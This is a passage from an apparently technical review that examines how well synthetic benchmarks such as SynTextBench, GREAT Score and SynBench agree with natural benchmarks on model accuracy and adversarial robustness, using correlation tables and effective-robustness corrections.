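For language models, Ko and colleagues compared SynTextBench with SentEval, a collection of natural benchmarks for sentence embeddings. Across nine models, the correlation between the two is 0.93 to 0.96, depending on how many sentences the program generates. With 8,192 sentences it is 0.96, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.99. The best rival measure has a correlation of 0.65 with SentEval.

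The comparison favored SynTextBench, which used 20 tasks of different difficulty, while each method it was compared with used one easy task, in which 20% of the new words are neutral. On 4,096 sentences from the easy task, most models' validation loss is a few millionths or less, and differences that small are little help in judging which model is better.

The "accuracy" in this comparison is an average over SentEval's 14 tasks, only seven of which are classification tasks. The other seven test whether a model's embeddings are closer for sentences that people consider more alike. Ko and colleagues rescale these similarity results to run from 0 to 100 before averaging. On that scale, the models' average similarity results range from 70 to 91, while their average classification accuracies range only from 83% to 89%. The similarity tasks therefore largely determine which models score highest.

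Separating the two kinds of task gives these correlations with the SynTextBench score at 8,192 sentences:

| Natural result | Correlation over nine models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 tasks | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Seven similarity tasks | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Seven classification tasks | 0.67 | 0.01 to 0.92 |

Ko and colleagues present SynTextBench as a test for sentence classification, but its agreement with natural benchmarks is weakest there. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the nine models come from only four families: three are versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and three of T5, and the last is DialogRPT.

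To measure robustness, Ko and colleagues used an attack program called PWWS, which replaces words one after another until the classifier makes a mistake. The more words it has to change, the more robust the model. On average over five datasets, PWWS had to change from 12.0% of the words for DialogRPT to 16.0% for RoBERTa-base. Ko and colleagues then averaged each model's accuracy and robustness ranks. The correlation between this combined ranking and the SynTextBench ranking was 0.76.

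SynTextBench's agreement with natural benchmarks comes mostly from accuracy. Calculated from the ranks in the paper, its correlation is 0.88 with accuracy but only 0.45 with robustness, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with nine models. RoBERTa-base is the most robust of the nine but ranks seventh on SynTextBench, while ST5 ranks first on SynTextBench and sixth in robustness. The natural accuracy ranking predicts robustness better than SynTextBench does, with a correlation of 0.67.

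Ko and colleagues also use the score to check whether contrastive training improves a model, and they illustrate this with T5 and ST5. Their data contain two more pairs of the same kind:

| Model before and after contrastive training | SynTextBench score | SentEval average | Words changed before an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, ST5 | 0.130, 0.223 | 82.8, 90.2 | 12.2%, 13.2% |
| BERT-base, DiffCSE-B | 0.152, 0.156 | 83.5, 86.8 | 13.8%, 13.9% |
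| RoBERTa-base, DiffCSE-R | 0.129, 0.196 | 83.8, 88.2 | 16.0%, 14.6% |

In the first pair, the SynTextBench score, the natural average and the robustness all rise. In the second, the natural average rises by more than three points, but the score barely moves, and with 32,768 sentences it falls slightly. The RoBERTa pair matters most for the trade-off, because training raises the natural average but lowers robustness, while the score rises by half. The score combines accuracy and margins between vectors in a single number, which does not reflect that the model has become easier to attack with word substitutions.

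### GREAT Score and tests written by language models

GREAT Score comes closer to a direct comparison, because it and its natural benchmark both concern changes to images. Li and colleagues compared its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models with that of RobustBench, which uses robust accuracy on real photographs. The rank correlation is 0.66 before calibration and 0.90 after. Treating these as ordinary correlations gives 95% intervals of about 0.26 to 0.87 and 0.74 to 0.96.

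The first figure is the fairer test of whether confidence on generated images predicts robustness on real ones. The second figure relies on a calibration that uses attack results, and its interval doesn't account for choosing the best of four ways to compute confidences. A tester who has to run an attack anyway could use the attack's ranking directly.

When language models write the tests, agreement with natural benchmarks depends on the task. Maheshwari and colleagues found that such tests reproduce models' results on natural data well for recognising what a user wants, but not for finding names in a text. One likely reason is that a request needs a single label, while a text with names needs the exact boundaries and type of each one, so the generator has more chances to make a mistake. Diabolocom, the software company behind the study, says the aim is to help people choose a model when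 they have little or no annotated data. For that purpose, a test can be too easy or too hard as long as it ranks the models correctly.

Even the ranking can depend on which model generated the test, as it did for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in RankJudge. Agreement between two generated tests is reassuring, but both could still differ from natural data in the same way.

### Do the gaps agree?

Almost none of this evidence concerns the size of the robustness gap, the difference between a model's standard and robust accuracy. The SynBench paper contains enough figures for a rough comparison on three vision transformers:

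| Gap in percentage points | ViT-Ti/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 62.9 | 41.0 |
| SVHN | 47.3 | 60.2 | 60.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 39.6 | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| Gaussian images | 25.2 | 43.5 | 43.2 |

As the models get larger, the gap shrinks on CIFAR-10 and grows on SVHN, so no generated test could match both trends. The Gaussian images happen to show the same trend as SVHN.

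Much of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in percentage points, since a model that starts with 48% accuracy can't lose 60 points. As a share of standard accuracy, the loss falls with model size on all three natural datasets. On CIFAR-10 it is 99% for ViT-Ti/16, 66% for ViT-B/16 and 42% for ViT-L/16. On SVHN it falls from 99% to 92% and then 88%, and on TinyImageNet from 92% to 55% and then 36%.

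ViT-L/16 keeps far more of its accuracy under attack than ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but the Gaussian test doesn't show this gap. On the Gaussian images, the three models lose 97%, 94% and 94% of their accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those on the natural datasets, because the attacks and budgets differ. On all three natural datasets, the more accurate models are also more robust, so there is no trade-off across these models.

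### Synthetic and natural shifts

Earlier work on distorted photographs found a similar problem. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on synthetic and natural shifts. The synthetic shifts included noise, blur and adversarial attacks. The natural shifts came from new photographs, such as ones collected in the same way as ImageNet or ones showing everyday objects in unusual positions.

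A plain correlation would mislead here, because better models tend to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues therefore predicted each model's accuracy on the new photographs from its standard accuracy and measured what was left over:

$$\text{effective robustness}=a_{\text{shift}}-\beta(a_{\text{standard}}),$$

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. If models with 75% standard accuracy usually get 63% on the new photographs, one that gets 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Models that were robust to synthetic distortions had little or no effective robustness to natural changes. Training on much larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but not consistently.

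The same correction can be applied to SynTextBench with its published ranks. With accuracy rank held constant, the correlation between the SynTextBench score and robustness is

$$\frac{0.45-0.88\times0.67}{\sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.67^2)}}\approx-0.40.$$

Nine models are too few to conclude that the relation is negative, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.42. But the positive correlation of 0.45 disappears, so these data show no sign that the score predicts robustness beyond what accuracy already predicts.

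Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for CLIP, where robustness to small pixel changes did not reliably carry over to hard natural photographs or difficult generated images.

Images from a generative model may be a better guide than noise and blur because they can show a familiar object in a new place, which is closer to what happens in natural photographs. However, in the ImageNet-D training experiment, most of the advantage of training on generated images did not carry over to the real photographs in ObjectNet.

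That experiment used one small network and changed the training data, so it can't show whether a generated test ranks existing models correctly. In CNS-Bench, from 2025, the ranking of models can change as a style gets stronger, so a generated test might agree with natural photographs at one strength and disagree at another. If the tester picks the strength after seeing the results on natural photographs, the agreement has the same weakness as SynBench's new covariance.
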